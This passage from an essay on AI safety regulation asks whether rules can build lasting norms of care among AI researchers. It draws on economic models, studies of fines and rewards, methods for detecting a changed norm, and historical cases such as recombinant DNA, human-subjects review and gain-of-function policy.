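Without a rule, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the specialist to reach at least 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though it already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever the developer does, so it stops working on safety and still collects half the revenue. The specialist then does just enough to comply. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has this effect.

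The last row shows how a stronger rule can help both firms. Both would earn more if each added 0.5, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If the developer added 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer's payoff would fall to 0.125. If both firms face requirements, each can add more knowing that the other will too. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device and note that firms would be willing to pay for it.

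A weak rule on specialists can backfire in every version of the model with costs of this general form, as long as both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This holds even if the firms can renegotiate their revenue shares. A rule that covers only the developer never backfires. However, the model has no competing developers, and it assumes that specialists can only make an AI system safer. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a system can in fact make it less safe.

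This model leaves out a possible effect on norms. If specialists ran most of the safety tests, engineers at the developer might come to see testing as someone else's job. They would then no longer disapprove of a release without tests, and the rule would have weakened a norm at the company that knows the AI system best.

### Why the two results are compatible

Acemoglu and Jackson warn against rules that are too strict because, in their model, colleagues won't enforce a rule that is far from their own practice. Laufer and colleagues address a different problem when they warn against rules that are too weak. Everyone in their model obeys the rule, but one firm can pass its safety work to another.

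A small first step can avoid both problems if it goes slightly beyond current practice and covers both AI developers and the companies that adapt their models. Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak when it requires no more than firms already do, so Acemoglu and Jackson's gradual tightening, which starts by requiring slightly more, is not weak in this sense. In Laufer and colleagues' model, raising the requirement slightly above current practice for both the developer and the company adapting its model makes the product safer and, in a wide range of cases, leaves both better off. An AI law could start this way and tighten as staff got used to each step.

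The government has to keep tightening the rule, though. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, finds the evidence unclear on whether weak rules lead to stronger ones. They might make strict rules seem more normal, or they might let opponents argue that AI already has enough regulation. The original law could include the later steps, so that stopping would require a new vote. Acemoglu and Jackson's gradual path does not depend on surprise, so a published timetable would not undermine it.

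Gradual tightening also takes time. In the model, each step lasts until a new group has formed its habits. In an AI company, that might mean waiting for a new AI model or a year's new recruits, so four steps could take several years. If a catastrophe could happen sooner, a government would have reason to accept more resistance and pay for the inspections and penalties needed to enforce a strict rule immediately.

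### When a penalty weakens the motive for care

So far, penalties have failed because they were too small to outweigh other incentives. Penalties can also weaken existing incentives. Crowding out occurs when requiring an act, fining people for neglecting it, or paying them to do it weakens their personal or social motives for doing it.

The best-known example is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). For 20 weeks in 1998, they counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. These centres removed the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had a fine.

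The six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the other centres, the average fell slightly over the same periods, from 10 to 9 to 8. So the fine roughly doubled lateness, and lateness did not fall back when the fine was abolished.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what a centre would do about persistent lateness, and had avoided finding out. The small fine let them infer that nothing worse would happen. A more familiar explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers who had to wait, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

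For AI, the two explanations call for different precautions. If the first is right, a government that introduces modest fines should make clear that it can impose much harsher penalties, such as suspending a company's licence to train large models. If the second is right, the government should explain that the rule is meant to prevent the harm untested models could do, so that companies don't treat the fine as the price of skipping a test.

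A French town seems to have done both. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents through a working group and stressed the trouble that lateness caused for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the different result, but the town adopted them all together, so we can't tell which mattered. They also compare only one year with the next, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

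Crowding out may be less common than the fame of Gneezy and Rustichini's Haifa study suggests. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described similar day-care centres to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral concerns in the way the Haifa study had suggested. But people may misjudge how they would act, particularly if they think of themselves as someone who would never treat a fine as the price of keeping a teacher late.

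Other experiments help explain when penalties do harm. Deschamps and Pénin cite a 2006 study by Mulder and colleagues, in which sanctions could significantly reduce cooperation among people who already trusted each other a great deal. They also describe research on blood donation in which moderate payments reduced the supply and larger ones increased it again. These results suggest that penalties are most dangerous when they are small, flat, and imposed without consultation on people who were already fairly careful, as some AI laboratories may be.

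### Crowding out in the esteem model

The esteem model shows how this could prevent a field from tipping. In the earlier example, where a careful researcher gives up 3 and earns up to 5 in esteem, a penalty of 1 for carelessness lowers the tipping threshold from 60% to 40%. But suppose colleagues give less esteem for care once the law requires it, so the most a careful researcher can earn falls from 5 to 3. A researcher who expects a share x of her colleagues to be careful should then be careful only if 3x − 3 is greater than −1, so the threshold rises to 67%.

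This could make researchers careless when they were about to become careful. Researchers who expect 65% of their colleagues to be careful would become careful without the rule. Under the rule, their payoff is −1.05 if they are careful and −1 if they are careless, so they become careless, and their expectations of each other fall until nobody is careful. The government would then see widespread carelessness and might wrongly conclude that the rule had been needed.

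With a penalty of 1, the rule does harm whenever the maximum esteem falls below 3.33. The government could compensate by raising the penalty. At a maximum esteem of 3, a penalty of 1.2 brings the threshold back to 60%, and a larger one lowers it further. But a larger penalty can't make the norm outlast the rule. If the government repealed the rule and the maximum esteem stayed at 3, a researcher would gain only as much from being careful as she gave up, even if all her colleagues were careful. The Haifa case is a warning, because the parents did not go back to being punctual when the fine ended.

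A mandate could also raise the esteem for care, an effect economists call crowding in. If colleagues took the law as proof that carelessly built models are dangerous, and the maximum esteem rose to 6, a penalty of 1 would lower the threshold to 33%. Nobody has measured how a legal requirement changes AI researchers' esteem for care.

### Would regulation turn researchers against safety?

Researchers might also think less of care if they associated it with people trying to stop their work. Steven Byrnes feared that regulation meant to slow AI research would have this effect. He also expected attempts to pass such regulation to fail, because voters, politicians and businesses value technology for the jobs it creates and the diseases it cures. Advocates would then lose goodwill in the laboratories without getting a law.

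Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and that many of them also see AI as a serious risk, so pushing for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She also objects to the idea that advocating regulation would betray researchers, because they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She fears that if advocates keep describing their own proposals as a betrayal, researchers are more likely to see them that way.

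Her moral argument may be right, but researchers could resent a restriction even if they had no right to do what it forbids. Her point about shared concern is more useful for predicting how they will react, but it applies more to some rules than to others. Far more researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey wanted additional safety research than wanted slower progress, so a requirement to test models would probably cause less resentment than a limit on training them. Some AI researchers opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models.

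Grace's best practical answer is that people other than safety advocates can propose a rule. Even if researchers would see a proposal from safety advocates as an attack, they might react differently to the same proposal from a professional society or a group of respected engineers. Either could make it without reinforcing the idea that safety belongs to a rival camp.

Grace also doubts that regulators need to understand AI well to slow it down, since poorly informed rules often slow things down. That may be true when a government only wants delay, but a government that wants researchers to report careless colleagues and admire careful ones needs them to respect the rule, and they are unlikely to respect a rule they can see is poorly informed.

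### Rewards in place of penalties

A government could avoid some resentment by rewarding companies for safety work instead of punishing carelessness. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for companies that do safety research and for customers who buy AI systems with a safety certificate. Companies with good safety records would also get priority for government contracts, and perhaps three organisations a year would receive a presidential medal. He argues that in the United States such measures are more realistic than mandates, and that they would strengthen the position of people at AI companies who already care about safety.

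In the esteem model, a reward of 1 for care lowers the threshold exactly as much as a penalty of 1 for carelessness, so the case for rewards depends on their effect on esteem. Deschamps and Pénin cite work by Fehr and Gächter suggesting that penalties are more likely than rewards to damage people's own motives, because people often take a reward as encouragement. But the research on blood donation shows that payments can backfire too. Rewards also cost the government more as more people earn them, while a penalty that everyone avoids costs it little beyond inspections.

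Arbel's strongest evidence is about prestige. The Baldrige Award, an American prize for quality in business, carries no money, yet a study for the government agency behind it estimated that its benefits exceeded its costs by about 820 to 1. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but safer workplaces may be more likely to join, so the difference doesn't show how many injuries the programme prevents.

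Companies might game rewards by claiming tax credits for work that mainly makes their models more capable. Arbel proposes audits to address this. One of his own examples suggests that companies can also fake prestige, which he thinks they can't do reliably. He reports that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but left the team with only 1% to 2%. A company can gain prestige from such a promise long before outsiders learn whether it followed through.

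Rewards are least effective when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In Grace's mixed game with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a reward for restraint would have to exceed 7, as would a fine for building. The government would have to pay that reward to both players for as long as the temptation lasted. A medal might persuade a company to run another week of tests, but probably not to give up a large lead.

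The table matches conditions in which a field might start to the design that these results favour.

| Starting condition | Design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are the main witnesses, and practice is far below what is needed | Begin just above current practice and tighten on a published timetable; reward or protect people who report | Acemoglu and Jackson |
| A catastrophe could happen before gradual tightening is complete | A strict rule at once, with outside inspectors and penalties large enough to make full compliance the only equilibrium | Acemoglu and Jackson |
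| Developers can leave safety work to the firms that adapt their models | Requirements on both, above what each already does | Laufer and colleagues |
| Researchers are already fairly careful because they feel a duty or value their colleagues' esteem | No small flat fines; consult researchers, explain the harm and keep a severe sanction in reserve | Gneezy and Rustichini; Deschamps and Pénin |
| Researchers see safety advocates as opponents | Proposals from people researchers respect; rewards and prizes before penalties | Grace; Arbel |
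| Cutting corners could win a very large prize | Lasting penalties or controls on speed, since small fines and rewards will not offset the prize | Han and colleagues; Grace's mixed game |

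## How to tell a changed norm from compliance

While a rule is in force, a field that would stay careful after repeal can look the same to an inspector as one that would not. To tell them apart, someone has to look for conduct that fear of a penalty doesn't explain. Four tests can help:

1. Conduct improves where the rule does not reach.
2. People do more than the rule asks.
3. Colleagues, and not only inspectors, punish lapses.
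4. The conduct survives repeal, or a period without enforcement.

### What each test rules out

France banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (Fong, Craig and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of smokers with smoke-free homes rose from 23.2% before the law to 37.2% five years after it. Fear of a fine can't explain this rise, because the law didn't apply to homes. *Impact of public smoking bans on children's exposure to tobacco smoke*, a systematic review, reports that more than half of the studies it covered found less exposure at home after public bans. An AI company would show the same sign of a changed norm if it began to examine models below a regulation's compute threshold as thoroughly as those above it.

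Conduct that a rule doesn't cover can also improve for reasons unrelated to norms. France ran media campaigns about second-hand smoke before each phase of its smoking ban, and a father who learned from them that smoke harms children might stop smoking indoors whatever other fathers did. An AI company that has already built testing software for its largest model may run it on smaller models because this costs almost nothing.

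Doing more than a rule requires is weaker evidence of a changed norm than it seems. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, in *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp mills in four countries. Over 30 years, stricter rules and growing political pressure made the mills much cleaner, and many went beyond what the law required. But Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that plants already below their legal limits often cut their discharges further when regulators issued fines, even if the fines went to other plants. A manager who can't control discharges exactly may leave a wider margin when she sees that the regulator is strict. An AI company might run three weeks of tests when the law requires two, in case inspectors reject some of the results. Extra care is better evidence of a norm if inspectors would never see it, or if it doesn't change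 with the fines.

Disapproval from colleagues is closer to what Bicchieri means by a social norm. If an engineer rushes a test and her colleagues stop inviting her onto their projects, they can't be careful only out of habit, since people rarely reproach one another for lacking a habit. But they might be careful only because they fear inspectors, since her lapse could get the whole company fined. Disapproval of a lapse that no law forbids would be better evidence of a norm. Counting reprimands isn't a reliable way to measure disapproval, because a strong norm leaves few lapses to punish. A researcher can instead describe a lapse to staff and ask how their colleagues would react.

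Repealing a law is the most direct test of whether conduct depends on it. In 1997, Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas*, report that 97% of riders wore helmets before the change. By May 1998, 52% did in Arkansas and 66% in Texas. Those who kept wearing helmets may have done so to protect themselves rather than to follow a norm.

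Young riders in Texas are more revealing, because the law still required anyone under 21 to wear a helmet. Among injured young riders, helmet use fell from about 83% in the months before the change to 64% in 1998. Young riders may have been copying older ones, in which case relaxing a rule for some people weakened a norm among others. But police also found the law harder to enforce once they had to guess a rider's age.

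Two studies found that compulsory voting did not create a lasting habit of voting. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) estimates that compulsion raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 percentage points in the Swiss canton of Vaud, but the effect disappeared quickly after the law was abolished. In Austria, Gaebler, Potrafke and Roesel (2019) found an increase of 3.5 points that also disappeared, and some evidence that compulsion had crowded out people's own motives for taking part in politics.

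If engineers drop a safety practice after the rule requiring it is repealed, that is evidence against the claim that a norm can outlast its rule. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a norm can guide unseen conduct while the rule is in force. Even a real norm could collapse after repeal, because engineers may conclude from the government's decision to abolish a testing requirement that the danger was exaggerated. A cleaner test would be a period in which the law stays in force but the regulator runs out of money for inspections.

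### What can pass for a changed norm

The simplest thing to mistake for a changed norm is compliance under inspection, which may cover only what an inspector can see. In 1998, when Florida still required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, virtually every rider in a roadside survey wore one. But only 65% wore helmets that met the federal safety standard, according to *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal*, a summary by NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

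Organisations can do something similar through symbolic compliance, in which they adopt the documents and offices a rule requires but leave the work unchanged. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising Edelman's research, explains that employers therefore had to decide for themselves what the law meant and how to measure compliance.

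Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) found that complaint procedures for nonunion employees grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983, although no law directly required them. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews evidence that many such measures did little. Employers often gave their equal-opportunity offices no real authority to change how managers behaved. Diversity training did little for women and minorities, but agreements that held employers to specific hiring and promotion targets brought more of them into management.

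The symbols also misled the courts. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the mere existence of such policies as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. Krieger and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a woman accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. Under her employer's procedure, she was supposed to report harassment to that same supervisor and had no protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do".

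Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on policies without scrutinising them. This may be partly because judges who already favoured the employer looked for a policy to cite. Even so, the research suggests that people who assess organisations can come to accept the same symbols of compliance as the organisations do. Judges were most likely to accept a policy without scrutiny when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intentions. A regulator who has to decide how hard an AI company looked for dangers in its model would be in much the same position.

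Edelman's findings make two of the tests harder to apply. Employers adopted complaint procedures that no law required, so anyone counting them would have concluded that employers were going beyond compliance. An AI company could likewise publish a safety policy for models below the compute threshold and never act on it. The tests therefore need to measure work rather than documents. Knowing how many releases a safety team has delayed, and how often managers overruled it, is more informative than knowing that the team exists.

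Turnover can also look like a change of norm. Suppose two companies each employ 40 careful researchers and 60 careless ones, and a new law covers only one of them. If 30 careless researchers move from the covered company to the other, the careful share rises from 40% to 57% at the first and falls to 31% at the second, although no one has become more or less careful. The departures might help a norm form later, because those who stay see more care around them. But if 20 careful researchers left the covered company instead, because they found the paperwork intolerable, its careful share would fall from 40% to 25%.

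Finally, a law often follows an accident, and the accident might have made researchers more careful even without the law. The table shows how each of these imitations would do on the four tests.

| What looks like a changed norm | Better conduct where the rule does not reach | More than the rule asks | Colleagues punish lapses | Survives repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance under inspection | No | Possibly, as a safety margin | Only if a lapse could cost them too | No |
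| Symbolic compliance | On paper | On paper | No | On paper |
| Turnover | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | While the same people stay |
| Reaction to an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | While people remember it |

A change caused by turnover or by a reaction to an accident could pass every test. The accident may even have created a real norm, but the law would not be the cause. Finding the cause requires following the same people over time and comparing them with others who heard about the accident but were not subject to the law.

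### A study of AI researchers

Such a study could focus on one practice, such as finishing tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. It would need to survey researchers at companies whose models are above the law's compute threshold, researchers in the same country whose models are below it, and researchers in a country with no such law. Each person would answer two main questions: how many of your colleagues finish the tests before a release, and how many think that a team ought to? The first question measures empirical expectations and the second measures normative ones. A bonus for accurate guesses, like the one Lane and colleagues used, would encourage people to think about their answers.

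The French smoking surveys are a good model for when to conduct surveys. Fong and colleagues interviewed people just before the ban, about eight months after it took effect in bars, and again four years later. They re-interviewed 73% of the original participants in the second round and recruited new people to replace the rest. They asked smokers whether they had smoked on their last visit to a bar and whether they had seen others smoking there. Both figures fell from over 95% to below 4%, which makes it less likely that smokers were hiding their own conduct. Engineers could similarly report what they had seen their colleagues do.

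Smokers' support for smoke-free bars also rose, from 29% before the law to 61% after it, and then to 77%. These figures measure smokers' own opinions, but the AI study would also need to measure what researchers think others believe. If researchers came to expect colleagues to finish the tests, but didn't expect anyone to mind unfinished ones, the law would have produced compliance without a norm. A changed norm would be the better explanation if both expectations rose, including for precautions the law doesn't mention.

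Suppose the study found the following shares of researchers who think most of their colleagues would disapprove of a release before the tests were complete. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered researchers | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| Uncovered researchers in the same country | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Researchers in another country | 40% | 44% | +4 points |

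The usual method for analysing such results, difference-in-differences, subtracts the 10-point rise among uncovered researchers in the same country from the 25-point rise among covered researchers, leaving 15 points. The rise among uncovered researchers serves as an estimate of how much the figure for covered researchers would have risen without the law. If an accident worried everyone equally and accounts for the whole 10-point rise, the law raised the figure for covered researchers by 15 points.

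But advocates of regulation expect a law to influence researchers it doesn't cover too. Researchers on both sides of the threshold go to the same conferences and change jobs, so a norm that takes hold on one side should spread to the other. Suppose the law caused 6 of the 10 points in this way and the accident caused only 4. The law then raised the figure for covered researchers by 25 − 4 = 21 points, and the 15-point gap understates its effect. This happens because the method subtracts every change in the comparison group, including any the policy caused, as Butts (2021) shows in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers*.

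If the law had worked perfectly and both groups had risen from 40% to 65%, the gap between them would have been zero. A government that looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

The gap can also exaggerate the improvement. If careless researchers leave covered companies for uncovered ones, as in the turnover example, the law widens the gap by making the comparison group worse.

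### What a second comparison group adds

Researchers in another country can help separate the law's effect from the accident's. If they heard about the accident but the law didn't affect them, their 4-point rise is an estimate of the accident's effect everywhere. The law's effect on covered researchers is then 25 − 4 = 21 points, and its spillover to uncovered researchers in the same country is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

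A small spillover can matter a lot if it reaches many people. If the law covers a quarter of the country's researchers, its average effect on all of them is 0.25 × 21 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.75 points, and nearly half of that comes from researchers the law does not cover.

These estimates depend on two assumptions set out in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026). The first is that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and the second is that the law did not affect the second comparison group at all. The paper describes a study of new factories in which economists left neighbouring counties out of that group because the factories might have affected them too. A study of AI researchers would have to exclude foreign researchers who work for a covered company or often collaborate with its staff. The law would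 probably still have some influence on the rest, since researchers everywhere read the same papers. If the law caused 2 of the 4 points of change abroad, its effect on covered researchers was 23 points rather than 21.

The 6-point spillover might also come from something other than colleagues' influence, such as a national debate about the law. One could check by comparing uncovered researchers who work closely with covered ones to those who don't. If the first group changed much more, colleagues' influence would be the more likely explanation.

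### Practical limits

Only a few companies train the largest models, so even a large survey of their staff may reveal little about the law's effect. Researchers at the same company share managers and deadlines, and their answers tend to be similar. Suppose a survey reaches 100 researchers at each of five companies, and the correlation between two colleagues' answers is 0.1. By the standard formula for such samples, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. The margin of error on a figure of 65% then grows from about 4 points to about 14, almost as large as the gap in the example. Surveying the same companies repeatedly makes it possible to control for lasting differences between them, but not for the effect of a new head of safety who arrives in the same year as the law.

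Governments also tend to announce rules long before they take effect, and companies start preparing then. If the figure for covered researchers had already risen from 40% to 55% by the time the law took effect, a study that began then would measure a rise of 10 points rather than 25. A company might keep its next model just below the threshold to avoid the law, which would move its staff from the covered group to the uncovered one. The study should begin before the government announces the law and keep each researcher in her original group.

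Confidentiality may be the hardest problem. Companies treat their testing as a trade secret, and engineers may not trust a survey to protect them. A university or another outside body could hold the answers, and questions about an imaginary release would not require anyone to disclose a real one. The law also makes some people less honest, because once it is in force, a covered engineer who says her team skips tests is admitting to a violation, while an uncovered engineer is not. Covered teams would then seem to have improved even if they had only become less willing to admit to skipping tests. Asking about precautions that the law doesn't require would reduce this bias, because neither engineer would have a violation to hide.

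## What happened when other fields were regulated

Nobody ran a study of that kind when the United States regulated recombinant DNA, experiments on human subjects, work that makes pathogens more dangerous, or nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. This section relies instead on the histories of these four fields. They cover who acted first and what the rules required, but contain little about what people expected of their colleagues, so one can apply the four tests of a changed norm only roughly.

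### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the product in bacteria. They had long-standing habits for handling germs, but no shared rule about which combinations were too risky to make. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape the laboratory and infect people.

Scientists raised these worries at a meeting in June 1973, which led the biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll to write a letter of warning. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg then asked researchers to pause the most dangerous experiments and hold a conference on the risks. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to draft guidelines.

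Berg's committee could not punish scientists who ignored the moratorium it called for in *Science* in July 1974. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines.

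The moratorium is good evidence of a norm, since researchers gave up experiments they wanted to do and no law required it. The norm was also unusually easy to follow, because it lasted about seven months, covered only some kinds of experiment, and researchers could comply simply by not doing them. Once the work resumed, they needed to know what kind of laboratory each experiment required, which a letter in a journal could not settle.

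In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines that included many of the Asilomar principles, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. NIH enforces them through its grants. An institution must register a biosafety committee as a condition of funding, and it must report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately after certain exposures, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (2026). The guidelines don't apply to institutions without NIH money. A draft replacement, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover many more biological hazards and apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. For institutions that receive none, NIH only asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance.

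Politicians gave biologists another reason to be careful. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating whether to ban all recombinant DNA research, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT. Some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. A biologist who followed the guidelines in 1976 might have done so because she feared the bacteria, her colleagues' disapproval, the loss of a grant, or a stricter law.

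Competition could still outweigh all of these. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the insulin gene and used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the lapse only months later, from a journalist.

As laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, NIH relaxed the guidelines, slowly at first and then quickly in the early 1980s. The episode probably set research back by two or three years at most. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so proposing a change could look like trying to break the rules. A legislature that writes a compute threshold into law could repeat this mistake, because the models the threshold is meant to cover may change faster than biology did.

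Biologists dropped the strictest precautions once NIH allowed it. By then they had come to think the danger was small, and keeping the precautions would have wasted their time. This case therefore can't show whether researchers keep following a norm after its rule is repealed if the danger remains.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) cite the first NIH guidelines in *Self-Regulation of Science* as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. The moratorium is better evidence than the guidelines, because by 1976 the scientists were regulating themselves under the oversight of a funder that could withdraw their funding.

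### Research on human subjects

In 1964, the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical rules for medical experiments on people, but most researchers didn't follow its principles until much later. American campaigners for mandatory consent faced a widespread belief that researchers already behaved ethically without oversight, according to the American College of Surgeons (2022).

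Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, attacked that belief in a 1966 article describing many unethical studies. He did not want new regulation. *Beecher's Bombshell* (2016), published by PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, cites the historian Laura Stark's view that he hoped to reform researchers' priorities while preserving their discretion. Beecher left out references to the studies he criticised, partly to protect the researchers from liability.

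Beecher was trying to change a norm without a rule. He had written in 1958 that most ethical lapses came from "ignorance or thoughtlessness", and if so, an article that made doctors think might be enough. His friend Jay Katz, a Yale ethicist, disagreed and thought researchers' good intentions were too weak a protection for their subjects (Proto, 2011). An ambitious researcher may know that he ought to ask for consent and still fear that his patients will refuse.

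In February 1966, four months before Beecher's article appeared, the US Public Health Service began requiring researchers' colleagues to review experiments on people before it would fund them. Despite this rule, the agency continued the Tuskegee study, which it had begun in 1932. Its doctors observed Black men with syphilis without treating them, even after penicillin became available. The study ended only after the *New York Times* exposed it in July 1972.

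Congress passed the National Research Act less than two years after the exposure, and it became law on July 12, 1974, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Research Act Protects Human Research Subjects*. According to The Hastings Center, the Act created a national commission on research ethics, adopted institutional review boards as the model for oversight, and led to regulations for federally funded researchers. A review board is a committee that must approve a study before it begins. The commission's 1978 Belmont Report set out the principles that the boards apply.

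The boards have become normal. According to the American College of Surgeons, starting a clinical research project today almost means applying to one. *Ethics and Clinical Research*, an essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Beecher's article of the same title, finds that researchers, institutions, funders and journals all take ethical conduct seriously. The journals are the strongest evidence of a norm, because their editors can punish researchers whom the federal rules don't cover by refusing to publish unapproved studies.

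It is harder to tell whether researchers value the boards or merely put up with them. In *Scientists Behaving Badly* (2005), Martinson, Anderson and de Vries asked 3,247 NIH-funded scientists about their conduct over the previous three years. While 0.3% admitted to ignoring major requirements for protecting human subjects, 7.6% admitted to getting around minor ones. We would expect this pattern from people who believe in protecting subjects but resent some of the procedure. Many of the respondents did no research on people, so both rates must be higher among those who did. Scientists may also be more ashamed or afraid to admit a major violation than a minor one, which would exaggerate the difference between the rates.

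Some of the procedure may also be symbolic compliance. The American College of Surgeons asks surgeons how they can be certain a patient has understood them, and who wrote the consent form they use. A board can check that the patient signed the form, but only the people in the room know whether anyone explained it properly. A hurried researcher may take the signature as proof that he has done his duty. This makes Beecher's preference for professional judgement look more reasonable, because a researcher who has satisfied the board may stop asking whether the study is right.

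Regulation may also make researchers too cautious. Some commentators mentioned in the anniversary essay believe that anxiety about ethics delayed Ebola research until opportunities to learn had passed.

Of the four cases, the National Research Act of 1974 comes closest to showing that a law created a norm. Many researchers thought outside review was unnecessary before the Act, and those who trained later have never worked without it. But public attitudes to doctors, patients' rights and race were changing in the same years, and the Tuskegee study would have shocked researchers even if Congress had done nothing. Congress has never repealed the Act, so nobody knows what researchers would do without it.

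### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn what would make them spread or kill more easily. They hope to recognise a dangerous strain in nature before it causes a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause one. These experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research.

The dispute became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka announced that they had changed bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. As in 1974, scientists acted first. Leading flu researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work in January 2012, initially for 60 days and eventually for about a year. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they resumed without having persuaded their critics. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that Lone Simonsen, a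 Danish epidemiologist then working in the United States, observed that scientists like to think of themselves as the good guys and wondered whether they really were.

The government then changed its rules repeatedly. In 2012 and 2014, it issued policies on research that others could misuse. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing proposals. In May 2024, it announced a broader policy that was to take effect a year later.

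The 2024 policy nearly united the two camps. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that scientists who had warned against impeding useful research were "largely optimistic" about it. One of them, the biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall, welcomed its recognition that some research is necessary in a crisis. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had called for stricter oversight for a decade, also supported the policy in an article summarised in *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Neither side got everything it wanted, but both could have told their colleagues to follow the policy.

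The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

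The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research with any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review proposals that might fall under the ban. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves certain foreign institutions or people.

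A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and the government may treat her violation as her institution's too. By Acemoglu and Jackson's reasoning, this will discourage reporting, because a laboratory technician who notices an undeclared experiment has to consider that the whole university might lose its grants if she reports it. The policy also allows the panel to audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous, so enforcement does not depend only on reports from colleagues.

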